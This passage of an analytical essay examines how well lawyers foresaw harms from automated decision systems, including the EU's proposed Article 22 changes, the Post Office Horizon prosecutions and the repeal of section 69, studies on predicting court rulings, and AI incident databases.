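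In both cases the company that refused the card had also made the automated decision, so the gap between agency and bank did not arise. The Berlin fine came almost two years before the CJEU recognised the right to an explanation, which suggests that some regulators had never accepted the narrow reading of 2017. But both authorities punished the companies for failing to explain the refusals, not for the refusals. The public still does not know why the software turned down people with good credit, so neither case shows whether the software was biased, used bad data or was simply strict.

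### The proposal to amend Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The new wording would permit a company to make a significant decision solely by automated means in the same three situations as now. On paper this changes little, since a decision outside those situations would still be unlawful.

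The more important change concerns contracts. The EU's data protection authorities have read "necessary" strictly, so a company cannot rely on a contract to justify an automated decision if a less intrusive method would work as well. Under the Commission's wording, a decision could be necessary "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". A bank could then automate its refusals even if its staff could easily make those decisions. It is less clear whether this would help a credit agency, because the agency normally has no contract with the applicant.

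Member states were divided about the proposal. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed a compromise text that appeared to have dropped the change to Article 22's structure. By May an amendment to the article was back. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), the member state negotiators' revised compromise text, restores the "right not to be subject" to automated decisions. But its preamble appears to keep the Commission's practical point that a company may automate a decision a human could have taken.

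A less noticed change to access requests may matter as much to rejected applicants. The Commission wanted to let companies refuse requests made for purposes "other than the protection of their data", which could include preparing a lawsuit against a lender. The May text instead requires the company to show that the person making the request has an abusive intention, although its preamble lists an intention to adversely affect a court case as an example.

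The member states agreed their negotiating position on October 21, 2026. Reports on it dealt mostly with cookies, AI training and the definition of personal data. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, and expects the European Parliament to settle its own position in February. Members of Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to Rijo (2026) in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. Talks on a final text can start only after Parliament has voted. For now, Article 22 remains in force as the CJEU has interpreted it.

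## The Post Office Horizon prosecutions

In 1999, the British Post Office began keeping its branch accounts in software called Horizon. Prosecutors and courts treated Horizon's figures as proof that people had stolen money. According to Elkington (2024), courts convicted more than 900 people of theft and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 based on its data. A rule like Article 22 would not have applied to Horizon, because the software made no decisions about anyone.

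English law used to require prosecutors to show that a computer was working properly before using its output as evidence. Parliament repealed that rule in 1999 on the advice of the Law Commission, the official law reform body for England and Wales. The advice was careful and widely supported, but it was wrong, whereas the lawyers whom Australian officials ignored over Robodebt were right.

### From a shortfall to a conviction

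Sub-postmasters are self-employed people who run post office branches under contract. Horizon, which Fujitsu supplied, recorded each transaction at the counter and calculated how much cash the branch should have. If it calculated £20,000 and the sub-postmaster counted £17,000, the Post Office treated the £3,000 difference as a real loss and demanded the money. A sub-postmaster who could neither pay nor find the mistake might enter £20,000 as the cash count so that the branch could open the next day. Prosecutors charged this as false accounting, even when no money had gone missing.

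The Post Office investigated these cases and conducted about 700 of the prosecutions in its own name, so it was the alleged victim, the investigator and the prosecutor. It and Fujitsu also held the records that could show whether Horizon had made an error.

### The rule that Parliament repealed

Section 69 of the *Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984* set two main conditions for using a computer document to prove a fact. There had to be no reasonable grounds for believing that improper use of the computer had made the document inaccurate. The computer also had to have been working properly at the time, unless any fault could not have affected the document. Prosecutors could prove that these conditions were met with a signed certificate or a witness.

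The rule was weaker than it looks, because in *R v Shephard* (1992) the House of Lords, then the highest court, held that prosecutors would rarely need an expert to satisfy it. Someone who knew what the computer was supposed to do could testify that it was doing so. The witness in that case was a store detective, who vouched for the shop's tills.

Section 69 could also be too strict. The Law Commission's consultation paper *Evidence in Criminal Proceedings* (1995) describes a drink-driving case in which a court excluded a breath test because the machine's clock was wrong, although the alcohol reading was sound. The House of Lords later reversed that decision. In another trial, lawyers spent between 15 and 20 hours proving that a chain of linked computers, one of them in Oklahoma, worked. The Commission had good reason to want a change, but it proposed to repeal section 69 without replacing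 it.

### The Commission's premises

The Commission believed that most computer errors either are obvious or come from someone entering the wrong data. Its support for this was one sentence by Colin Tapper, an Oxford law professor. On this view, section 69 tested for the wrong thing, because it required proof that the computer was working. *The Law Commission and section 69* (Christie, 2023) traces Tapper's sentence to a passage that criticised the rules on computer evidence in civil cases as too lax. Elsewhere Tapper had called the results of the criminal rule satisfactory. Christie is convincing about how the Commission used the sentence, but the consultation paper also cites a 1987 report in which Tapper opposed special hurdles for computer evidence.

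Horizon contained errors that sub-postmasters could not see. Christie gives the example of the "receipts and payments mismatch" bug, which could occur when a user took certain legitimate steps to clear a discrepancy. The branch's screen then showed a balanced account while the central system recorded a shortfall, for which the sub-postmaster was liable.

The premise would not have justified the repeal even if it had been true of most errors, because people correct obvious errors before they reach court. For example, if 20 of 10,000 sub-postmasters steal from their branches in a year and a hidden fault creates false shortfalls at 20 others, the accounts are right at 99.8 percent of branches. But investigators look only at the 40 branches with unexplained shortfalls, and half of those sub-postmasters are innocent. A court needs to know how often the software is wrong in cases like the one before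 it, which can be far more often than it is wrong overall.

The Commission also argued that computers should be treated like any other machine. Under the common law (rules made by judges), courts presume that a mechanical instrument was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary, and judges had already applied this presumption to speedometers, traffic lights and breath-testing machines. But a broken speedometer tends to be wrong for everyone who drives the car, and anyone can check it against another one. Horizon could work for years in one branch and fail in another after an unusual sequence of keystrokes, and a sub-postmaster often had no independent record to compare it with.

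The Commission also observed, correctly, that even the manager in charge of a large computer system might not know enough about it to say whether it was working, and that networks were making systems still harder to examine. But this gave courts little basis for presuming that the systems worked. The experts it quoted wanted better safeguards. Stephen Castell, a computer consultant, thought organisations should have to build and run systems to standards that courts could trust. Alistair Kelman, a barrister, and Richard Sizer, of the British Computer Society, had proposed in 1982 that whoever ran a system should give the court a seven-part statement covering matters such as testing, updates and security.

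The most important premise was that defendants could challenge computer evidence. The Commission worried that defence lawyers would raise "smoke-screens" about the general fallibility of computers and that juries would too easily find a reasonable doubt. It recognised that defendants often would not know whether somebody else's computer had worked, but thought they could ask the court to order disclosure, and that a judge could exclude the evidence as unfair if the prosecution did not have the information either. The consultation paper came close to identifying the flaw in a footnote about a case involving cash machines, which noted that if the prosecution does not know how a system works, the defence may be unable to find out.

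The Commission did not consider that a prosecutor might withhold the information it had. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, asked repeatedly for Horizon's error records before her trial in 2010 but did not get the ones she needed. A Fujitsu engineer testified in support of the system. The jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and she went to prison while pregnant. The Post Office and Fujitsu already knew about the mismatch bug. In 2013 a barrister advising the Post Office concluded that the engineer had failed to disclose faults he knew about. Defendants also struggled to get enough legal aid to hire their own experts, according to Christie.

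### Who supported the repeal

In its 1997 final report, quoted in the Law Gazette, the Commission wrote that the "vast majority" of respondents agreed the new approach would work fairly. Christie lists five responses in favour of repeal, from the Post Office, the Inland Revenue, BT, the Crown Prosecution Service and the Department of Trade and Industry. All five organisations were more likely to rely on computer records in court than to have to challenge them.

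Even so, the Crown Prosecution Service (1995) qualified the Commission's main premise. It agreed that data entry was probably the biggest problem, but wrote that software faults, hardware faults and tampering were "not without significance".

The Post Office (1995) wrote to the Commission twice, and in July it called section 69 "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint". In October it explained that many sub-postmasters now did their accounts on a computer, and that the sub-postmaster was frequently the only person who could give the evidence section 69 required. Without a confession or other direct evidence, the Post Office might therefore be unable to prove theft or false accounting. Four years before Horizon, the Commission had a description of the kind of prosecution that would later go wrong.

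The Commission was also reassured because it knew of no problems in countries without a special rule, including Scotland. This was weak evidence, because undetected computer errors go unreported. Scottish courts later wrongly convicted sub-postmasters on Horizon evidence too.

### What the courts and the inquiry found

About 550 sub-postmasters sued the Post Office in *Bates v Post Office*. In March 2019 the High Court ruled that the Post Office owed them a duty of good faith under their contracts. That December it found that faults in Horizon had caused false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could alter a branch's accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had long denied. Section 69's first condition, on improper use, might have prompted questions about who had access to the accounts, but the presumption did not.

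In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the 42 convictions before it. It held that the Post Office had known of serious doubts about Horizon's reliability and had failed to investigate or disclose them, so those 39 defendants could not have had a fair trial. It upheld the other three convictions because the case against those defendants did not depend on Horizon.

By early 2024 the courts had overturned only about 100 convictions. Parliament quashed most of the rest by statute that May, without examining individual cases. Ministers accepted that this would clear some guilty people. The Dutch government similarly included some people who had not been wronged when it recognised childcare benefit victims as a group.

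Sir Wyn Williams, who chaired the public inquiry, published the first volume of his report in July 2025. He concluded that senior people at the Post Office should have known that Horizon was faulty, but "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" (Payne 2025, *Post Office bosses 'maintained fiction' Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*). He also found that at least 59 people had contemplated suicide, and that there was a "real possibility" that 13 had killed themselves because of the scandal (The Independent, *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*).

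The other five volumes will cover how it happened. Sir Wyn Williams wrote in July that he was still some months from finishing them and would publish them together (*Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, 2026). Police are waiting for the volumes before recommending charges to prosecutors, according to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*.

### The rule or the secrecy

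The 2021 judgment can be used to defend the repeal, because the Court of Appeal blamed the Post Office's failure to investigate and disclose, not the presumption. Under the Commission's scheme, a defendant needed only some evidence that the computer might have been faulty, such as Horizon's error records. The prosecution would then have had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that it was working. Paul Marshall, a barrister who represented some of the convicted sub-postmasters and opposes the presumption, made much the same point about disclosure. In a letter published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2026), he wrote that revealing the known flaws would almost certainly have undermined every prosecution.

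Section 69 might not have protected many people anyway. After *Shephard*, the Post Office could probably have satisfied it by calling a Fujitsu employee, as it did at Misra's trial. In the 1990s, while section 69 was in force, courts convicted sub-postmasters on figures from Capture, an earlier Post Office program. *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (Flinders, 2026) reports that an influential group has told the Post Office there is a "clear case" that these convictions are unsafe.

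Some evidence points the other way. The Post Office's 1995 letter shows that it still considered section 69 a real obstacle three years after *Shephard*. Christie also cites the case of Munden, a police officer who was convicted of attempted deception after telling his bank that money had disappeared from his account. The appeal court overturned the conviction because the bank refused to supply evidence to support its claims about its computers.

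As the legal commentator David Allen Green describes in *Computer says guilty* (2023), section 69 made the prosecution show that the computer was working, and its repeal left the defendant to show that it was not. This slightly overstates the change, since a defendant needed only to raise a doubt. But raising a doubt still required some facts, and a sub-postmaster had to know which faults to ask about. The repeal probably did not cause most of the wrongful convictions by itself, but it made concealment easier by removing the one stage at which the Post Office had to offer evidence about its system without being asked.

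### Dissent from 1993 onwards

Some people warned of the danger early. In January 1993 Michael Turner, a forensic computer examiner, wrote to three trade papers about *Shephard*, predicting that courts would follow the maxim "it's been printed by a computer, so it must be true". In 1997 Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, warned in an online newsgroup that without section 69 the state could interpret computer evidence more or less as it liked. Kelman repeated the warning in the *Law Society Gazette* in May 1998.

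These warnings described the mechanism correctly but were too general to identify a particular system or its victims. They reached few people who could act on them. Kelman has said that the Commission never contacted him or Sizer, although it quoted their book. In December 1998 a Home Office minister called the Commission's report "thorough and comprehensive", according to Hansard (1998), the official record of Parliament. The report contained 50 recommendations, and its passage on computers was a small part of a long review of hearsay, the rules on second-hand evidence.

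The critics also had no proven wrongful conviction to cite. In 2006 Kelman wrote that he and Sizer believed nobody in the United Kingdom had yet been wrongly convicted because of inaccurate computer evidence, but courts had already been convicting sub-postmasters on Horizon data for years. The secrecy that kept those defendants from proving their innocence also kept the critics from citing their cases, which would have been the best example.

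Stephen Mason, a barrister who edits a textbook on electronic evidence, has argued since 2010 that the presumption is false. In *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), he dates his interest to *Job v Halifax*, a customer's lawsuit over disputed cash withdrawals. He gave the subject its own chapter in the textbook's 2010 edition, and the chapter's reviewers formed a working group of lawyers and computer specialists, according to The Barrister's *Evidence from computers*.

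Mason's chapter appeared a decade after the repeal, in a book for specialists. Judges could have reconsidered the presumption, since it is a common-law rule, but only if a defendant had enough evidence to contest it. The sub-postmasters were best placed to bring that challenge, but they lacked the records and the money.

The government asked for advice after the *Bates* judgments. Marshall, Christie, Mason and others sent the Ministry of Justice their proposals in November 2020, according to *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020), an announcement by the Institute of Advanced Legal Studies in London. The ministry did not consult the public until more than four years later.

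### The reform debate since 2025

In its call for evidence *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, which ran from 21 January to 15 April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked whether the presumption was still fit for purpose. Ian Jeffery, chief executive of the Law Society, which represents solicitors, told the Law Gazette that the relaxed rule had contributed to the Post Office miscarriages of justice.

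Few of the specialists want section 69 back. Ladkin, Littlewood and colleagues (2020), in *The Law Commission presumption concerning the dependability of computer evidence*, argue that neither section 69 nor the presumption fits how software behaves. A large program almost always contains faults, so whether it was working properly has no simple answer, and it is more useful to ask how likely it is to have produced the particular error.

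In *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence*, Lawal, Paul and colleagues (2025) also consider both rules outdated and want courts to scrutinise complicated systems more closely than simple ones. That would avoid wasting time on disputes like the one over a breath-testing machine's clock, but courts would need a way to tell early in a case which systems are complicated. Elkington would rather have judges warn juries about the weaknesses of computer evidence than exclude it. A warning is easy to give, but Misra's jury heard her lawyers question Horizon and still convicted her. Without the error records, jurors given a warning would have had to guess whether it applied to her case.

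In September 2026 the Ministry of Justice page was still labelled "closed call for evidence", a label that government websites normally replace when they publish an outcome. The Starmer government, which issued the call, had left office by then.

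## Which kinds of legal foresight worked

In each of the seven cases, someone gave a warning that proved at least partly right, but the earliest such warning never stopped the practice. The table grades one or two of the best early warnings in each case on timing, specificity, mechanism, scale and victims, and uptake.

| Case | Warning and date | How specific | Right mechanism? | Scale and victims? | Uptake |
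|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan's MiDAS | Citron's article, 2008, five years before launch | Named kinds of failure, not a system | Yes on notice and default rulings, no on programmers | Missed the 400 percent penalties | No sign that the agency read it |
| Robodebt | Government lawyers, 2014, before Cabinet approval | Named the calculation and the law it might break | Yes | Not discussed | Officials read it and left it out of the Cabinet proposal |
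| Dutch childcare benefits | State Advocate, 2009; Palmen's memo, 2017 | Named a way of calculating debts (2009) and one investigation (2017) | Yes on the debts, but neither identified the nationality factor | Palmen counted about 300 people | Officials did not follow either |
| SyRI | Council of State's Advisory Division, 2014, before the rules took effect | Named the breadth of the data and the lack of notification | Right about the law; nobody outside examined the model | Unknown | The minister changed details; a court struck the rules down in 2020 |
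| American credit scoring | CFPB, 2012; legal scholars, 2014–16 | The CFPB named one input, the scholars types of problem | Right about proxies in one alleged case, mostly silent on thin files and pricing | Named the groups, without figures | One lender settled in 2025 |
| European credit scoring | Legal scholars, 2001–21 | Argued over particular words | Right about the gap between agency and bank, divided on explanations | Hardly discussed | The CJEU closed the gap in 2023 |
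| Post Office Horizon | Turner, Anderson and Kelman, 1993–98, before launch | Named the legal rule, not a system | Yes | Not discussed | Parliament repealed the safeguard anyway |

Selecting the best warnings makes lawyers' foresight look better than it was. A table of the most authoritative legal opinions would show much worse foresight, because it would include the Law Commission's advice on computer evidence, the Dutch judgments before October 2019 and the Australian Ombudsman's 2017 report.

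### Reading one statute closely

The Australian government lawyers made the most precise forecast of legality in the seven cases. The statute set unemployment benefit by the fortnight, but the proposal used a year's income, so they could see the mismatch without knowing how the software worked. Lawyers had the same advantage wherever they could compare a specific feature of a system with a specific legal requirement, as with Rotterdam's list of inputs or the Finnish lender's scorecard.

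Close reading did much worse when a case depended on words with more than one reasonable meaning. Wachter and colleagues read the GDPR carefully and were still wrong about what "meaningful information" covers. The Dutch State Advocate and the Council of State read the same benefits law and disagreed about what a parent owed. The kind of provision therefore seems to matter more than the skill of the reader, since words like "year" and "fortnight" leave courts little room for interpretation.

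### How well lawyers predict rulings

Predicting whether something is legal partly means predicting what judges will do, and researchers have measured how well lawyers do this. *The supreme court forecasting project* (Ruger, Kim and colleagues) compared a statistical model's predictions with those of legal specialists for the cases argued before the US Supreme Court in the term that began in October 2002. *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making* (Martin, Quinn and colleagues, 2004), by the same team, also describes the comparison. The model used six facts about each case, such as its subject, the lower court it came from and the type of party appealing, and learned from 628 earlier decisions by the same nine justices. The 83 experts could use any information they liked. Most were law professors, and 38 had clerked for a justice. The model and the experts both made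 their predictions before oral argument.

The model correctly predicted 75 percent of the 68 outcomes, while the experts' individual predictions were right 59.1 percent of the time. The gap narrows if the experts' majority view on each case counts as one prediction. If another expert had broken the seven ties correctly at the usual rate, the experts would have scored about 65 percent, and the difference would no longer be statistically significant. The experts were slightly better than the model at predicting individual justices' votes. They did badly on outcomes largely because they misjudged Sandra Day O'Connor, whose vote was often decisive.

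Even 65 percent is not impressive, because the Court has historically ruled for the party bringing the appeal at least 66 percent of the time, according to Adam Feldman, who writes a newsletter of Supreme Court statistics. In a typical term, someone who predicted a win for that party in every case would have done at least as well as the experts.

The experts did much better than the model on cases about judicial power, most of which concerned narrow points of procedure. In one, about whether a defendant could move a lawsuit from a state court to a federal one, all three experts correctly predicted a unanimous ruling, while the model predicted a 5–4 ruling the other way. There were only eight such cases, so the evidence is limited. But the question about Robodebt was of this type, because the answer depended more on the text of a statute than on the judges' politics.

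AI has since predicted case outcomes better than the human crowd. *The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz 2026) trained a model on fifteen years of Supreme Court filings, arguments and decisions. The model predicted 82 percent of the outcomes in the term that began in October 2024, compared with 76 percent for the leading aggregator of human predictions. The humans did better on individual votes. Judicial power cases were again easy to predict, and criminal procedure cases were hard. The scores aren't directly comparable with those from 2002, because this model had transcripts of the oral arguments.

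General-purpose AI models seem to be weaker on narrow legal points. In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every case argued in the following term. They concluded that the usual accuracy measures overstated the models' ability, because much of the accuracy came from knowing how the justices normally vote. The models predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically prominent cases that the Court decided on technical grounds. Newer models may well do better.

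Most disputes about automated decisions never reach a supreme court. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026) studied 102,721 ordinary American lawsuits. Each time someone filed a document, a model estimated the probability that the plaintiff would win, lose or settle, using only what was on the record by then. Its predictions were right for 61 percent of the documents, compared with 45 percent for always guessing a settlement. The model put the probability of a win or a loss above 90 percent for only about one document in twenty, but those predictions were right at least 95 percent of the time.

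The researchers measured uncertainty by entropy, which is −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each outcome. Entropy is 0 if one outcome is certain and about 1.10 if three outcomes are equally likely. Probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 percent give 0.80. They compared their full model with a basic one that used little more than the type of case and the parties. When the two disagreed about the most predictable documents, the full model was right 90 percent of the time and the basic one 2 percent. For the least predictable documents, adding information about facts, judges and similar cases did not help. If the same is true of arguments over new legislation, more scholarship in 2017 would not have settled whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation.

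Lawyers also tend to be too sure of themselves. In *Insightful or Wishful*, Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010) asked American lawyers with a case heading for trial what minimum result they would count as a win and how likely they were to get it. The 481 lawyers whose cases ended in time to be counted put the chance at 64 percent on average, and 57 percent succeeded. The most confident fell furthest short of their estimates. Those who were 86 to 100 percent sure succeeded only 70 percent of the time (UCI News, *Lawyers tend to be overconfident about case outcomes, study finds*). Experience made no difference, and neither did asking lawyers to list reasons they might fail.

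Unlike professors, these lawyers had clients to please, so the results apply better to claimants' lawyers and campaigners than to scholars. The results also suggest giving more weight to a warning that the listener doesn't want to hear, such as the 2014 advice on Robodebt. When the researchers contacted the lawyers again, 66 percent believed they had reached their original goal, nine percentage points more than had reached it. A lawyer's later recollection of having foreseen a scandal, like Stephen Geskey's testimony in the Michigan case, therefore deserves less trust than a document written at the time.

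### When the leading authority is wrong

In the model of ordinary lawsuits, the strongest predictor was how the most similar earlier cases had ended. Careful lawyers reason in much the same way, and they are usually right to. But if a top court rejects 99 appeals against a harsh rule and allows the hundredth, a lawyer who relies on precedent will be right 99 times and wrong about the ruling that ends the practice. The same would have happened to a lawyer who relied on precedent to advise Dutch parents between 2012 and 2019.

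In four of the seven cases, a highly regarded body gave an answer that later proved wrong. These were the Dutch Council of State, the Law Commission, the Australian Ombudsman and, on credit agencies, Germany's Federal Court of Justice. The Council of State and the Ombudsman relied on incomplete files from the agencies they were supposed to check. The Law Commission's known supporters were organisations that benefited from making computer evidence easier to use in court.

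Less senior people had also disagreed before the authorities changed their minds. Some Dutch lower courts had ruled for parents, Carney had ruled against averaging, and specialists quoted by the Law Commission had asked for stronger safeguards. Persistent disagreement like this is a reason to doubt settled law, but a weak one, because lower courts are sometimes wrong and we can't tell from these cases how often.

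### Learning from earlier failures

Citron made the best forecast of a failure, since the kind of default rulings she had found in child support cases occurred again in Michigan. Her generalisation was less accurate about who was to blame for the bad rules. The CFPB's warning about college default rates also came from studying one market, and it was more useful to a lender than anything in the general articles on credit scoring.

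Failures seem to recur, as the averaging of earnings did in Michigan and Australia. Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari (2023), in *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool to Raise Awareness*, list four pairs of similar incidents. In one pair, Google's software labelled Black people as gorillas in 2015, and Meta's labelled Black men as primates in 2021. The researchers believe a major reason for such repetition is that developers don't know about earlier incidents. Four hand-picked pairs can't establish this, and ignorance does not explain why Robodebt continued after officials had read legal advice against it.

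In *AI Mismatches*, Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025) tried to turn past cases into a method of prediction. They drew a list of risk factors from 774 cases, of which 261 had involved harm and 513 were ordinary commercial applications. Including the ordinary applications avoids studying only harmful cases. They advise teams to compare the accuracy a task needs with the accuracy they can realistically achieve. For example, moderately accurate speech recognition is good enough for voicemail but not for a court transcript. They have tried the method on only six case studies, so nobody knows whether it would identify bad projects in advance.

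The comparison fits the legal cases well. In all three, the organisation treated evidence that justified only an inquiry as proof. An average of a year's income was accurate enough to choose which files an officer should check, but it was used to establish debts. Michigan treated wage discrepancies as proof that people had lied, when they were only a reason to ask questions. Shortfalls in Horizon led to convictions, when they justified only looking for an explanation. A lawyer could check any new system for this mistake by comparing what the decision-maker must prove with what the software measures.

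### Broad warnings about secrecy and bias

Australia's Administrative Review Council, the Dutch Advisory Division in 2018, and Citron and Pasquale all gave general warnings that later events largely supported. None named the calculation, rule or lender that would cause trouble, so an official could accept the warnings without changing anything.

SyRI is an exception, because a complaint about secrecy stopped the system. A broad warning can evidently succeed where a legal test counts secrecy against the operator and a court can enforce that test. The general complaint about bias failed in the same case because it needed facts that nobody outside government had.

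Technical specialists also concentrate on particular kinds of harm. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares three lists: the risks that developers mention when they publish models on Hugging Face, the risks in a collection of 43 academic and industry frameworks, and 869 events in the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports of harm. The figures are shares of each list.

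| Type of harm | Developers' warnings | Researchers' warnings | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use, such as fraud | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | under 1% | 7% | 2% |

Developers wrote most about discrimination and toxic content, which made up 44 percent of their warnings but 27 percent of the incidents. Rao and colleagues conclude that both groups have blind spots about fraud and misinformation.

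The percentages measure attention, not foresight. A single entry such as "criminals will use this for fraud" could correctly predict a thousand incidents and still be a tiny share of a researcher's list. Which incidents are recorded also depends on what newspapers find interesting. The 2 percent figure may understate the harm from overreliance, because reporters write about an incorrect bill but seldom about the clerk who trusted the computer. Rao and colleagues also think that slow, systemic harms are under-reported.

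### Numbers, concealment and delay

Hardly anyone in the table predicted how many people a system would hurt. Statutes don't contain such figures, but agencies' planning documents sometimes do. Human Services expected about 783,000 Robodebt interventions in 2016–17, and about 60 percent of people in its 2015 pilots had not replied. Together, these figures imply roughly 470,000 interventions without a reply, the same order of magnitude as the 381,000 people the government eventually repaid. The match is partly luck, since the scheme ran for several years and not every unanswered letter led to a wrong debt. Still, a lawyer who had those two figures and knew that an unanswered letter became a debt could have usefully forecast the scheme's effects before the full launch.

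People outside the legal profession may be better than lawyers at predicting effects. *ECHO* (Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali, 2026) argues that experts can narrow the range of harms under discussion, while lay people may notice everyday consequences that experts overlook. The study asked people and an AI model to judge invented scenarios about hiring and medical diagnosis. It measured which harms seemed plausible, not which ones occur, so it doesn't settle who predicts better. Robodebt offers some support, because welfare organisations quickly pointed out how hard it was to find old payslips, a problem the 2014 legal advice had not dealt with.

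Legal writers expected organizations to keep their systems secret, but not to conceal problems with them. Citron and Pasquale wrote about companies that protect formulas as trade secrets, which is usually lawful. The Post Office kept known faults from defendants, and Australian officials misled the Ombudsman. The Law Commission had assumed that a defendant could get the relevant records by asking a judge. AI researchers have made a similar assumption. Boyarskaya and colleagues found that in some impact statements, researchers attributed bad intentions only to a technology's users, never to its developers.

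Slow redress surprised most lawyers too, although Edwards and Veale had doubted in 2017 that a legal right alone would help many people. Lawyers tend to treat a court victory as the end of a dispute. The woman who was refused a phone contract in Austria won in court in 2019 but was still seeking redress in 2025.

### Who knew, who was independent and who had power

A warning works best if it comes from someone who knows how the system operates, is free to talk about it and can make the operator stop, but few people met all three conditions.

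Government lawyers had the knowledge to foresee failures. They saw Robodebt while it was still a draft, and Palmen saw files that no outsider could have read. But they worked for the organisations they were criticising, and colleagues could reword their advice, fail to file it or ask for a more convenient opinion.

Scholars were independent, but most learned about a system only after it had started, and they could do no more than persuade. Tribunal members were also independent, and they could see a person's file and cancel the debt. But their rulings applied only to that person's case, and in Australia other recipients did not learn of them.

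The Australian and Dutch ombudsmen could only recommend changes, while data protection authorities can test software and impose fines. The Dutch data protection authority exposed the childcare benefits model's use of nationality, but only after the model had been scoring parents for about seven years.

Auditors produced the best figures. Michigan's Auditor General measured how often the fraud findings were wrong, which legal argument could not have established. But auditors usually can't measure errors until a system has made decisions, so they tend to arrive after the harm has begun. Amsterdam only partly avoided this problem, because its pilot exposed real applicants to wrongful investigations.

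Courts had independence and power but often didn't know how the systems worked. The Hague judges decided their case without that knowledge by making the government bear the consequences of its own secrecy. Courts in the Horizon prosecutions did roughly the opposite by presuming the computer was working.

### Why accurate warnings changed little

Australia offers a rare comparison because its government received nearly the same legal opinion several times, with different results. Social Services' lawyers doubted averaging in 2014, Carney ruled against it in 2017 and Clayton Utz advised against it in 2018. The Solicitor-General also advised against it in September 2019, and the government gave up the method within two months. The Solicitor-General had more authority within government, and a recipient's pending lawsuit meant the department would soon have to defend averaging in public.

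Other warnings failed for more ordinary reasons. Some never reached a decision-maker, such as the letters in British trade papers about computer evidence. Some contained a phrase that officials could use, like the Dutch State Advocate's remark that reducing an allowance to zero was "arguable". The Dutch minister responsible for SyRI understood the objection to secrecy but decided that catching fraud mattered more. Better writing might have helped the State Advocate's advice, but it would not have changed the minister's decision.

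A financial motive does not help much in predicting which automated systems will fail, because nearly every organisation that automates hopes to save or recover money, including those whose systems work properly. It does help to explain why these officials resisted. Michigan's agency, the Dutch tax administration and the Australian government all expected to gain from the debts, and the Post Office demanded shortfalls from its sub-postmasters.

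Most operators that changed course faced an authority that could penalize or overrule them. A court struck down the SyRI rules, Massachusetts made Earnest pay $2.5 million, and a Finnish tribunal threatened a lender with a €100,000 fine. Amsterdam dropped Smart Check without such a threat. It had decided beforehand which errors to count, so when the pilot went badly, officials had the evidence in their own figures.

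### False alarms and the missing hit rate

None of the seven cases contains a proven false alarm by a legal scholar. The closest is the claim that the Apple Card discriminated against women, which came from customers. Wrong forecasts of failure usually go unnoticed. The seven cases do include several wrong forecasts about legality, which are easier to identify because courts rule on the question.

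Many warnings have no known outcome. Nobody knows whether SyRI discriminated, or whether hearing officers deferred to MiDAS as Citron expected. Suppose that of 40 warnings, 12 came true, 4 were false alarms and 24 concerned systems that nobody had examined. The hit rate would be 75 percent if the unexamined systems were left out. If they were included, it could be anywhere from 30 percent, if all 24 warnings were wrong, to 90 percent, if all were right.

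The most serious objection to the comparison is that seven chosen cases can't support even a range like that. A lawyer who warned about every system would look just as good in the table. Citron's warning applied to almost any automated benefits system in the United States, and one disaster in Michigan doesn't show how many other systems ran without much trouble.

The objection is correct, and it rules out any claim that, for example, internal lawyers are right more often than scholars. But a single case can refute a claim that something never happens. SyRI shows that complaints about secrecy can stop a system, and the Dutch judgments show that a top court's settled case law is not always a safe guide. The comparison between the four Australian opinions also holds, because it is about what happened to the same advice within one case.

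Incident databases can't supply the missing rate, because they record harms and near misses but not the systems that worked. Their totals also differ. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) puts the AI Incident Database at 1,460 incidents and a similar monitor run by the OECD at 9,218. The two define and collect incidents differently. So many harms go unreported that even a database that counts some incidents twice probably undercounts the total.

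To calculate a real hit rate, researchers would need a list of systems compiled before anyone knew how they would turn out. Public registers like the one that includes Smart Check are a possible start. Researchers could draw a random sample from a register, collect every dated legal warning that applied to each system, and audit every system in the sample, including those that nobody had warned or complained about. The audits would be expensive, and the sample would miss systems that agencies chose not to register, which may be the ones that most need auditing.

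## What this implies for anticipating harms from advanced AI

Lawyers in the seven cases forecast best when they could compare one feature of a system with one legal requirement. A general-purpose model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, has no fixed task, so there is often no single feature to compare. Agents, which use such a model to work through email, websites and other software with little supervision, can also do things nobody asked for. But new technology often causes familiar problems, such as false promises to customers, which existing law already covers.

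### Chatbots and existing law

In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was flying after a grandmother's death, that passengers could apply for the bereavement discount after booking. The airline refused the refund because its policy did not allow later applications. It argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$800.

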